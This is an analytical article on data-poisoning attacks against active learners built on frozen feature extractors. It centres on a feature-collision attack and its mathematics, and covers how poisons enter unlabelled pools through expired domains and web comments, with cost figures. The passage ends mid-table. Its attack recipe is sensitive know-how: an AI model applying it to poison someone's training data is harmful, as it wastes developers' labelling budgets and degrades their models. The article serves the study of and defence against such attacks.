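# Data poisoning of active learning systems built on pre-trained feature extractors

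## Active learning, frozen feature extractors and poisoned data pools

Active learning trains a classifier by having the model select which unlabelled examples a human should label next. It suits problems where raw data is cheap but labels are expensive. The model selects from an unlabelled pool, which developers often fill with data from sources they do not control. This lets outsiders attempt data poisoning, which means harming a model by adding or altering its training data.

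Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, demonstrated a data poisoning attack especially suited to active learning. The attacker perturbs images or sounds of different classes until a pre-trained network gives them nearly the same features, and the active learner then selects them repeatedly.

### One round of pool-based active learning

The developer starts with a small labelled set, a much larger unlabelled pool and a labelling budget, which is the number of labels that can be requested. In each round, the current model predicts class probabilities for the examples in the pool. An acquisition function, the rule for choosing which examples to label, converts each prediction into a single score. A human annotator labels the highest-scoring examples, and the developer moves them into the labelled set and retrains the model. This repeats until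 the budget runs out.

*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2026) defines the selection step as taking the $B$ examples $x$ in the pool with the largest values of $A(x, M)$ in each round, where $M$ is the current model and $A$ is the acquisition function. The batch size $B$ varies considerably between studies. Müller and Böttinger's learner picks the single most uncertain example each time, while Nguyen and colleagues take 100 images per round for 20 rounds on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes.

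No person looks at a pool example until the acquisition function has picked it, so the model's scores are the only check on poisoned examples before that point. Scoring a very large pool is slow, so many implementations score only a subset in each round, and a poisoned example outside that subset cannot be selected until a later round.

### Three uncertainty scores

Many acquisition functions favour examples on which the model's prediction is uncertain. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for example $x$, with $C$ classes in all, and let $p_{(1)}(x)$ and $p_{(2)}(x)$ be the largest and second-largest of these probabilities. The three standard scores are:

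$$\text{entropy: } H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)\,\ln p_c(x)$$

$$\text{margin: } m(x) = p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)$$

$$\text{least confidence: } u(x) = 1 - p_{(1)}(x)$$

A learner selects the examples with the largest values when it uses entropy or least confidence, and those with the smallest values when it uses margin, since a small margin means that two classes are nearly tied.

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to one of ten classes and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine. The large class contributes $-0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.09$ to the entropy and the nine small ones together contribute $-0.1 \ln(0.1/9) \approx 0.45$, for a total of about 0.54 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). An even split between two classes gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and a uniform prediction over all ten gives the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats.

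| Prediction over ten classes | Entropy (nats) | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 50% on each of two classes | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% on every class | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

The scores separate these predictions differently. Entropy adds up contributions from every class, so the small probabilities on the remaining classes raise the 90% prediction's score most of the way to that of the even split. Margin separates the 90% prediction sharply from the even split but gives the even split and the uniform prediction the same value. Against an entropy-based learner, the ideal poisoned example is one whose prediction stays close to uniform however many labels the learner collects.

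Uncertainty scores are also less dependable than their popularity might suggest, even with nobody attacking. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, random selection had reached 78.7% accuracy by the fourth round, margin 82.6% and entropy only 67.0%. By round 20 the gap had mostly closed, at 89.8%, 91.2% and 89.4%. Anyone measuring the damage from poisoning should therefore compare a poisoned learner with a clean learner that uses the same acquisition function, because entropy can fall behind random selection without any help from an attacker. (Other acquisition functions select for diversity, spreading their choices over the feature space, and some combine diversity with uncertainty.)

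### A frozen extractor with a trained head

Labels are usually scarce in active learning, and a large network trained on a few hundred labels tends to memorise them. Developers therefore usually split the model in two. A feature extractor $f$, a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset, turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers called its features. A small classifier $g$, called the head, turns those features into class probabilities $g(f(x))$, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. The extractor is "frozen" if the developer does not train it further, so that only the head learns from the new labels.

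Müller and Böttinger used ResNet-50, an image network that takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and returns 2,048 features. It has more than 25 million trainable weights, while a linear head that maps its features to ten classes has 20,490. They left the extractor frozen, citing overfitting as the reason.

The other reason to freeze the extractor is to save computation. *Feature Alignment* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2024) describes a pipeline in which the developer runs the extractor once per example, stores the features, and retrains only a small classifier on them in each round. Wen and colleagues found, however, that a classifier on fixed features can choose less useful examples than a network fine-tuned every round, and that the extra labels this requires can cost more than the computation saved. Their pipeline also fine-tunes the whole network after the last round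 of selection, so the model that picks the examples differs from the deployed model. An attacker who controls selection in such a system certainly wastes labels, but the harm to the final model depends on how the fine-tuning goes.

A frozen extractor helps the attacker because only the head changes as labels arrive, so the features of a given example stay the same in every round. Anyone with a copy of the extractor can compute those features in advance, provided they resize and scale the input as the developer does.

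The March 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues uses this design, training a linear head on frozen features from DINOv2, a public image network from Meta. They also describe an optional small trained adapter between the two, but mention only the linear head in their experimental set-up. Their acquisition function uses a second frozen network, CLIP, which matches images to text. The function scores an image partly by how much CLIP's prediction differs from the head's, after a calibration step reduces each prediction to a short set of plausible classes. This method reached 91.6% on CIFAR-100, against 91.3% for the best rival method.

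The ten rival methods in that comparison ran on the same DINOv2 features, which suggests that a frozen extractor is now a common test setup. The experiments use public benchmarks, so they give little evidence of how many production systems use one. An attacker who knew only DINOv2 would presumably control only part of this score, since the rest depends on CLIP.

### Kinds of poisoning

Attackers poison data with different aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input without changing its other predictions. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify inputs that carry a trigger pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and classify all others normally. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the same three types in its taxonomy of attacks and calls an attack on overall accuracy "availability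 poisoning".

Whether a developer is likely to notice an attack depends on its aim. A developer with a clean test set will see an untargeted attack as a drop in accuracy, though perhaps only after spending the labelling budget. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned training data, points out that accuracy stays normal under targeted attacks and backdoors, because either the attack affects a single input or the trigger never appears in the clean test data.

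Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker assigns wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels look correct to a human, and the attacker does harm by changing the inputs. Han and colleagues model the change either as a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount or as a patch over a small region.

An attacker who can only add examples to an unlabelled pool does not control their labels, because the annotator supplies them afterwards. If the annotator labels correctly, every poison that comes through the pool is a clean-label poison. Müller and Böttinger's attack combines clean labels with an untargeted aim, which is a less common pairing than it might seem. The clean-label attacks that Han and colleagues study all pursue a single misclassification or a backdoor while trying to preserve overall accuracy. Evidence about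 the effectiveness of those attacks, or of defences against them, does not automatically apply to an attack on overall accuracy.

In active learning, a poisoned example has no effect on a head trained only on labelled examples unless the learner selects it, whereas in ordinary training it takes effect once it is in the dataset. Experimenters therefore report the poison selection rate, the share of injected poisoned examples that the learner sends for labelling, alongside the drop in accuracy. A high rate is harmful in itself because each selected poison uses up a label that the developer has paid for.

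### What the attacker knows and controls

The seriousness of a poisoning attack on an active learner with a frozen extractor depends heavily on the assumptions about the attacker. An attack that only an insider can carry out is much less worrying than one open to anyone with an internet connection. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

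| Part of the system | What knowledge or control of it offers an attacker | Assumption in Müller and Böttinger |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pool | Adding or replacing examples, and choosing their number and classes | Can add a small number of perturbed examples |
| Feature extractor $f$ | Computing the features of a poisoned example before injecting it | Knows which extractor the developer uses |
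| Head $g$ | Predicting the learner's scores exactly | No knowledge and no access |
| Acquisition function | Tailoring examples to the rule, for instance to a small margin | Does not know it |
| Labels | Teaching the model wrong answers directly | Cannot change them |

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker knows which extractor the system uses. Müller and Böttinger defend it by arguing that developers commonly choose from a short list of popular open models, such as ResNet-50 for images and YAMNet for audio. That seems fair for a team using a standard download, but much less so for one that has trained its own extractor or keeps its choice secret. The assumption about the pool needs separate evidence.

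### How outside data gets into a pool

Müller and Böttinger assume that active learners use data from untrusted sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether a stranger could exploit this. Many image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain expires because its owner stops paying for it, whoever buys it can serve any image at the listed address, and later users will get that image with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data at the same address.

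The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets from two data centres in May and August 2022, treated a domain as expired if every lookup failed, and then checked which expired domains a registrar would sell. At July 2023 prices, about 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned images. To see whether anybody still downloaded the images, they bought a few domains for each dataset and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none of them, and their server returned an error to every image request.

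The 0.01% figure measures access rather than harm. To test for harm, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on the result. The attack changed the classification of the chosen image in 60% of cases. They also looked for domains that had changed both owner and content, a possible sign that someone had already used the method, and found no malicious case in the two datasets they checked.

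None of this work involved active learning, but the attacker's access suits it fairly well. The buyer of an expired domain controls the image but not the caption. This is a handicap in ordinary training, but it hardly matters for an unlabelled pool, where an annotator will supply a new label anyway. Getting enough poisoned images into the pool is more of a problem. If 0.01% of the images are poisoned, the pool must contain five million to include 500 poisoned ones. An attacker could do better by concentrating on one subject, such as birds, and using the public captions to find domains that host pictures of it. A developer who assembled a pool of bird pictures from the same list would then collect more than 0.01% poisoned images.

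Some of these vulnerabilities have since been fixed. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes. The most widely used download tool gained an option to check them. Three newer datasets the researchers later examined had no hashes, and at least 0.01% of each was for sale for 1,000 dollars.

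Hash checks also reject many images that are probably harmless. Of the 3.3 million images originally in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash, probably mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the others. Requiring a match therefore discards most of the dataset. A team that gathers its own pool from the live web has no trusted earlier copy to compare with.

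Attackers could also reach training data without buying domains, by posting comments on other people's web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this route for language models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. Advertisements also let outsiders place text on a page, but they failed completely because the crawler did not capture their content. These figures apply to text and one set of filters, so a pool of images would need its own measurement.

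In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn developers not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content, and advise them to verify data before ingesting it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidance, includes expired domains among the risks.

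## Why colliding features are selected again and again

An attacker who can place images in a pool still needs the acquisition function to pick them. It picks Müller and Böttinger's colliding images because the head's predictions are uncertain for all of them, and labelling some does not reduce the uncertainty on the rest.

### The collision objective

The attacker starts from ordinary images or recordings of the classes the developer wants to recognise, known as base examples. For each base example $x$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

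$$\|f(x+\delta)-\mu\|_2+\beta\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the distance between the features of the perturbed example and the collision vector $\mu$, a point in feature space that the attacker fixes once and uses for every poison. The second term is the size of the perturbation. Keeping it small leaves the example looking like its original, so the annotator gives it the usual label and notices nothing odd. The number $\beta$ sets how much the attacker will give up on one term to improve the other. With $\beta = 0$, any amount of visible noise is acceptable in return for a closer collision, and with a very large $\beta$ the best perturbation is none at all. Müller and Böttinger used 0.00001 for images and 0.3 for audio.

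The attacker minimises this expression by gradient descent on the input, one example at a time. This requires a copy of the extractor's weights, but no knowledge of the head, the labels or the acquisition function, because they do not appear in the expression.

Collisions must exist for an extractor like ResNet-50, because no continuous function can turn 3,072 numbers into 2,048 and still give every input different features. Experiments have found that a small perturbation can reach a collision, which this argument alone does not prove.

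Earlier targeted attacks also used feature collisions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues that moves the features of a poison from one class towards those of a single target, so that the trained model assigns the target to the poison's class. Müller and Böttinger instead move examples of every class to one shared point in feature space. Zhu and colleagues warn that two inputs with similar features under one extractor may have different features under another. If the developer uses a different extractor from the one the attacker assumed, the poisons may be little more than slightly noisy training images.

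Müller and Böttinger set $\mu$ to the zero vector because they found that this helps gradient descent converge. They also argue that clean data almost never has all-zero features, so the learner will be uncertain about the poisons from the start. They report that zero worked better than a vector of ones or the average of the clean features, but give no figures for the comparison.

The attack has two refinements. First, the attacker prefers base examples that already lie close to $\mu$, since these need the least change. When $\mu$ is zero, these are the examples with the shortest feature vectors. Second, the attacker takes equal numbers from each class, because a greater variety of labels at $\mu$ keeps the learner more uncertain about that point. These preferences can conflict if the closest examples come mostly from a few classes, but an attacker could avoid this by choosing the closest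 examples within each class.

### From shared features to repeated selection

Müller and Böttinger attribute the repeated selection to the poisons having the same features but different labels, which keeps the learner highly uncertain about anything at $\mu$. They support this explanation with experiments but do not derive it. A derivation takes three steps. The first is theirs, and the other two follow from standard properties of cross-entropy and entropy.

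The first step of the explanation comes from Müller and Böttinger. The head receives only features, so it must give two examples with identical features the same prediction, even if one shows a horse and the other a ship.

**Step 2 (not in their paper).** Suppose the annotator has labelled $n$ poisons at $\mu$, and a fraction $q_c$ of them belong to class $c$. Cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise, is $-\ln p_y$ for an example with label $y$. Since the head must give all $n$ poisons the same prediction $p$, their average loss is

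$$-\sum_c q_c\ln p_c \;=\; H(q)+\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The last sum is never negative and equals zero only when $p=q$. The head therefore does best by predicting the label frequencies, which still leaves a loss of $H(q)$. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines the "optimal constant solution" as the prediction that minimises the average loss when the same prediction is made for every input. For cross-entropy, this is again the frequency of each label.

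**Step 3** is not in the paper. If ten classes are equally represented, the best prediction is 10% for each. Its entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the highest possible score. Adding labels in the same proportions does not change the best prediction. Clean examples can match the remaining poisons' score but not exceed it, so the learner keeps selecting poisons until it runs out of poisons or budget.

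The same formula shows how much the mix of classes matters:

| Labels at the shared point | Entropy of the best prediction (nats) |
|---|---|
| All from one class | 0 |
| Two classes equally | 0.69 |
| Five classes equally | 1.61 |
| Half from one class, the rest spread over nine | 1.79 |
| Ten classes equally | 2.30 |

If the colliding pictures all showed dogs, each label would push the prediction at $\mu$ further towards "dog". Once that prediction reached 90%, with the rest spread evenly, its entropy would be 0.54 nats, lower than that of a clean image on which two classes are tied, and the learner would move on. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) warns against labelling a batch of similar examples for this reason, because one label might settle all the others. That holds only if similar features imply similar labels,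 and the attacker's colliding images have different labels.

Margin and least confidence have the same weakness because both give a uniform prediction the best possible score. Margin scores a two-way tie just as highly, so clean examples can compete more easily for selection, but an attacker could also succeed with only two classes.

The derivation is weak in the early rounds because step 3 assumes that the labels at $\mu$ are already balanced. The learner cannot distinguish the poisons, so it effectively draws their classes at random. The entropy of the label frequencies is zero after one label and averages about 1.35 nats after five, 1.77 after ten and 2.21 after fifty. A head that fitted each label perfectly would become certain about $\mu$ after the first poison, and the learner might not pick another for a long time. A head that adjusts cautiously would barely change its prediction.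 For example, if it behaved as though it had already seen one label from each class, the first real label would lower the entropy only to 2.27 nats. The attack therefore needs a head that changes its prediction at $\mu$ slowly, and the zero vector helps to ensure this, for reasons given below.

Repeated selection can also happen without an attacker. *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes a pool with unlimited copies of four distinct inputs, the possible combinations of two yes-or-no attributes. One input belongs to class 0 in 40% of cases and to class 1 in 60%, the most even split of the four. Uncertainty sampling eventually queries this input "over and over again", as the paper's simulation confirmed.

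Their classifier, naive Bayes, estimates the overall class frequencies from the labelled examples. The repeated queries shift its estimate for class 0 from the true 30% towards 40%. It then misclassifies another input, estimating a 45% probability for class 0 when the true probability is 63%. They consider naive Bayes especially sensitive to such sampling bias, so the example is better evidence of repeated selection than of the damage a neural network would suffer.

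### Uncertainty that labels cannot remove

Entropy ranks the poisons so highly because it mixes uncertainty that more labels would reduce with uncertainty that they would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might give even odds on both questions, but only the second can be settled by looking up the answer. They call uncertainty about the word epistemic, or reducible, and uncertainty about the coin aleatoric, or irreducible. A model that outputs a single probability cannot express this difference, since it predicts 50% both for a coin that many recorded tosses have shown to be fair and for a coin it has no data on.

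Researchers commonly separate the two with a formula that Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state as

$$H[Y\mid x,D]\;=\;I[Y;\omega\mid x,D]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\omega\mid D)}\,H[Y\mid x,\omega]$$

Here $Y$ is the unknown label, $D$ is the labelled data and $\omega$ is the model's weights, which the data only partly determine. The left side is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over all plausible weights. The last term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which is the irreducible part of the uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ is the difference between the two, and it is large when plausible models are each confident but disagree. This part is reducible because more labels would rule out the wrong models.

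As labels arrive, the poisons' uncertainty shifts from one kind to the other, while their total entropy stays the same. The table shows this for an idealised learner that initially treats every set of ten class probabilities at $\mu$ as equally plausible. The values are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

| Labels at $\mu$ | Total entropy, classes balanced | Reducible part | Irreducible part | Total entropy if all labels agree |
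|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.37 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 2.10 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 2.30 | 0.07 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 0.13 |

After 50 balanced labels, another label at $\mu$ would give this learner almost no new information, but an entropy-based acquisition function still assigns the point its maximum score.

Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, use a different two-class measure, based on how well the labels seen so far support each class. Their formulas produce the same pattern. A region with no labels has a reducible uncertainty of 1 and an irreducible uncertainty of 0. With one label from each class, these become about 0.62 and 0.38, and with ten from each, about 0.33 and 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the reducible part is the better guide to which examples are worth labelling.

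Mukhoti and colleagues provide some experimental support. They added ambiguous handwritten digits to MNIST, a standard dataset, and trained networks on increasingly large portions of the combined data. The entropy of the predictions stayed roughly constant as the labelled data grew. They also point out that the usual benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so this weakness of entropy often goes unnoticed. A developer who has tested an acquisition function only on such benchmarks may therefore not know how it behaves when a pool contains hundreds of inputs that are ambiguous to the head.

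The head cannot tell the poisons apart, but a person can see at once that one shows a dog and another a ship. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the inputs are represented. In their example, two classes overlap when described by one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. The uncertainty at $\mu$ is likewise irreducible because the frozen extractor has discarded the information that distinguishes the poisons. Retraining the extractor can restore that information, and in Müller and Böttinger's experiments retraining cancelled the attack.

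Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that calling uncertainty "reducible" means little until one says which data the learner may collect. In Young's construction, all the training labels are coin flips from one region, but the learner is asked about a second region, whose labels reveal a hidden bit. No number of labels from the first region helps, while one noiseless label from the second is enough to determine the bit. An active learner facing poisons is in a harder position because it needs better features, which no example in the pool can provide while its extractor is frozen.

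### Zero features and a linear head

Müller and Böttinger do not derive the consequences of choosing $\mu = 0$. A linear head computes a score for each class, $s = W\zeta + b$, where $\zeta = f(x)$ is the feature vector, $W$ is the weight matrix and $b$ contains one bias per class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. If $\zeta = 0$, then $W\zeta = 0$ and the prediction is $\mathrm{softmax}(b)$, whatever weights the head has learned from clean data.

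Developers usually initialize the biases at or near zero, so this prediction is almost uniform before the annotator labels any poisons. It stays close to uniform unless the biases change a lot. If one of ten biases exceeds the others by 0.5, the entropy is still 2.29 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30.

This is a stronger reason for choosing all-zero features than their rarity in clean data, because unfamiliar inputs do not reliably produce uncertain predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues found that models trained on the same data can be confident or uncertain about the same unfamiliar input. Kang and colleagues found across eight datasets that predictions tend to move towards the label frequencies as inputs become less familiar. But they also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and the poisons are adversarial. An attacker who reaches zero features does not have to rely on unfamiliar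 inputs producing uncertainty or moving predictions towards the label frequencies.

Kang and colleagues also tested a similar situation. They took networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, set the input to one of the last layers to zero, and calculated what the biases alone would produce. The output was close to the label frequencies. These were whole networks trained on full datasets, so the result is only suggestive for a small head trained on a few dozen labels, where the biases may not have converged.

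Zero features also limit what the head can learn from the poisons. For one labelled example with prediction $p$ and label vector $y$ (1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere), the gradients of the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=(p-y)\,\zeta^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=p-y$$

The weight gradient is standard, and Ash and colleagues build an acquisition function on it. It is zero when $\zeta = 0$, so poisons that collide exactly at the zero vector can change only the biases, and the acquisition function would give them the lowest possible score. The changes to the biases also cancel if the labels are balanced and the prediction is uniform. Across ten poisons, one from each class, each bias receives ten contributions of 0.1 and one of $-1$, which sum to zero.

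These gradients also explain why the first few labels need not make the head certain about $\mu$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on an example with features $\zeta$ changes the scores at any other point $\zeta'$ by

$$-\eta\,(p-y)\,(\zeta^{\top}\zeta'+1)$$

The factor in the last bracket is 1 for two poisons at zero. For a clean example with 2,048 features averaging 0.5, the factor for its own scores is at least 513. A learning rate that suits clean data will therefore barely move the prediction at $\mu$, and labels from other classes can arrive before the head becomes confident there. If the poisons collided at the vector of ones, the factor would be 2,049, and the head could become confident after a single label. This may partly explain why zero worked best in Müller and Böttinger's trials, although they did not test this explanation.

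### Lost labels and a damaged head

Poisons can lower accuracy by using up the labelling budget and by distorting what the head has learned from clean data. If they take the entire budget, the only clean data the head learns from is the initial labelled set. For a linear head and an exact collision at zero, the gradients above suggest that lost labels cause nearly all the harm. An experimenter could check this by comparing the poisoned model with one trained on the clean labels alone. If both are equally accurate, lost labels explain the whole drop.

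Training details can make this result less exact. Developers usually minimise the average loss over all labelled examples. Müller and Böttinger's learner starts with 20 clean labels and requests 500 more. If all 500 are poisons, the clean examples make up 1/26 of the average, so each training step moves the weights much less than it would on clean data. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps or penalises large weights, the head may learn less from the 20 clean examples than it would have without the poison.

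A non-zero $\mu$ affects the weights directly. With balanced labels, training pushes the linear head towards equal scores for all classes at $\mu$. The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal, so if all the scores are equal at $\mu$, every boundary passes through it. The effect on clean predictions depends on where $\mu$ lies. If it points in a direction absent from the clean features, which is quite possible with 2,048 features and few labels, the head can equalise the scores at $\mu$ without changing its clean predictions. If $\mu$ is the average of the clean features, predictions for the clean examples around it become less certain and some may change.

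If the head has a hidden layer, poisoning can also do damage when $\mu$ is zero. A two-layer head first computes hidden values $h = \sigma(U\zeta + a)$, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and then the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(Vh + c)$. At $\zeta = 0$ the hidden values are $\sigma(a)$, which are generally not zero once training has moved the hidden biases $a$. The gradient for $U$ is still zero, but the gradient for $V$ is $(p-y)h^{\top}$. The head uses the same $V$ for clean examples, so contradictory labels at $\mu$ can disturb their predictions until the prediction at $\mu$ matches the label frequencies.

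A hidden layer also gives the head more freedom to treat the region around $\mu$ separately, which would protect the clean predictions. The mathematics does not determine which effect is larger, nor does it guarantee that the prediction at $\mu$ starts out uniform or changes slowly. Müller and Böttinger measured somewhat lower selection rates with two-layer heads.

| Head and collision | Labels lost | Effect on the head |
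|---|---|---|
| Linear, exactly at zero | Yes | Biases only, and little if classes are balanced |
| Linear, near zero | Yes | Small leftover features can change the weights |
| Linear, away from zero | Yes | All class boundaries pushed through $\mu$ |
| Two-layer, exactly at zero | Yes | Output weights can change once hidden values are non-zero |

In practice, collisions are only approximate. In Müller and Böttinger's experiments, the attacker's optimisation reduced the loss from about 66,451 to 108 on STL10 (photographs in ten classes), from 5,017 to 40 on CIFAR-10 (smaller photographs, also in ten classes) and from 24.6 to 0.49 on spoken commands. The final losses were 0.2%, 0.8% and 2% of the starting values. If the reported loss is a squared distance, as is common in code, the remaining distances are about 4%, 9% and 14% of the originals.

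These leftovers give each poison slightly different features, and a linear head with 2,048 inputs could in principle use the differences to memorise 500 contradictory labels. To assign 90% probability to a poison's labelled class and spread the rest evenly, the head needs a lead of $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$ in that class's score. Suppose the leftover features are a hundredth as long as clean ones. Weights large enough to create a lead of 4.4 from the leftovers could then create a lead of up to 440 on a clean example, possibly for the wrong class. Poisons with features near zero can therefore seriously damage a linear head if it trains long enough to memorise them. Müller and Böttinger used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and stopped training early. Both make memorising less likely.

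Memorising would also interfere with the attack. A head with such large weights would react strongly to the leftover features of the poisons still in the pool and could make confident but largely arbitrary predictions about them. The entropy of those predictions would fall, so the learner would select fewer of the poisons.

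## The original experiment on image and audio classifiers

Müller and Böttinger tested the attack in 2021 on three datasets, with a one-layer head and a two-layer head on each. In all six runs, the learner used at least 83% of its 500 queries on poisoned samples, and its accuracy fell by between 9 and 52 percentage points. The results are strong evidence that the attack can use up most of a labelling budget, but they show much less about why accuracy then falls.

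### Set-up

Two of the datasets, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, contain photographs in ten classes, at 96 by 96 and 32 by 32 pixels respectively. The third contains recordings of ten spoken commands, such as "left", "right" and "yes". Müller and Böttinger describe it as a subset of Google AudioSet, a collection of several hundred kinds of sound. They may have meant Speech Commands, a different Google dataset that consists of short spoken commands. The image features came from ResNet-50 and the audio features from YAMNet.

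Müller and Böttinger put 80% of each dataset into the learner's pool, made poisons from another 10% and measured accuracy on the last 10%. They do not list the sizes, so the figures here are worked out from the split. STL-10 has 500 labelled training images per class, according to *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning Using Lightweight Architectures* (2021), which makes 5,000 in all. That gives a pool of 4,000 clean images and matches the reported ratio of eight clean images to each poison. The same split gives about 40,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 and about 31,000 recordings for the commands dataset.

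The learner started with 20 clean labels. Müller and Böttinger added 500 poisons to the pool, 50 from each class, and let the learner request 500 labels, always for the example with the highest entropy. The labels came from the dataset instead of a human annotator, so every poison received its correct label. Müller and Böttinger also ran the same learner on a pool without poisons for comparison.

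The attacker knew the extractor but not the head or the acquisition function, and could not alter labels. The experiment also gave the attacker labelled examples from the same dataset as the pool, which the stated threat model leaves out. An attacker could easily collect and sort suitable pictures of horses and ships, but doing the same for medical scans would be much harder.

The attacker prefers base examples that already lie close to the collision vector, but this cannot have helped much on STL-10. The 10% set aside for poisons contained only about 500 images, so making 500 poisons used nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had about 5,000 images to choose from.

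Making the poisons took little computing power. On a laptop processor without a graphics card, making one poison took 113 seconds for STL-10, 93 for CIFAR-10 and 73 for audio. A full set of 500 would take between 10 and 16 hours at these rates.

### Results

| Dataset | Layers in head | Accuracy, clean pool | Accuracy, poisoned pool | Poison selection rate | Selection rate at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
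| STL-10 | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 1.6% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 1.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% |

With a one-layer head, the learner chose poisons for all 500 queries on all three datasets, even though clean images outnumbered poisons 80 to one on CIFAR-10. The one-layer heads' predictions for the collision vector evidently never became certain enough for the learner to query clean examples.

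The two-layer heads selected some clean images on STL-10 and CIFAR-10. Müller and Böttinger give only the final totals, so it is unclear whether the heads did so early, while the labels at the collision vector were still unbalanced, or late, after they had begun to fit the small differences between poisons.

The random rates look slightly too high. The 12.6% for STL-10 equals 500 queries divided by the 3,980 clean images left after the first 20 labels. Including the 500 poisons in the pool gives 11.2%. The error, if it is one, does not change the conclusion.

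Müller and Böttinger report a success rate of 94.8% "even when the poisoned samples are outnumbered 1:50 by clean training data". The 94.8% is the mean of the six selection rates in the table. The 1:50 ratio also appears to be an average, since the ratios for the three datasets are about 1:8, 1:80 and 1:62. The authors give the poisoned accuracy on STL-10 as 34% in the abstract, 36% in the conclusion and 34.7% in their table. The conference version's abstract also gives 34%.

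### Counting the clean labels

The number of clean labels each learner ended up with follows from its selection rate, and may indicate whether lost labels or a damaged head caused the drop in accuracy. At a rate of 86%, 430 of the 500 queries went to poisons and 70 to clean images. Including the 20 starting labels, the learner had 90 clean labels.

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare across datasets because the clean learner reached 86% on one and 25% on another. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so a fairer measure is the drop caused by poisoning divided by the clean learner's margin over 10%.

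| Dataset | Layers in head | Clean labels from 500 queries | Clean labels in total | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 51.5 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 16.5 | 50% |
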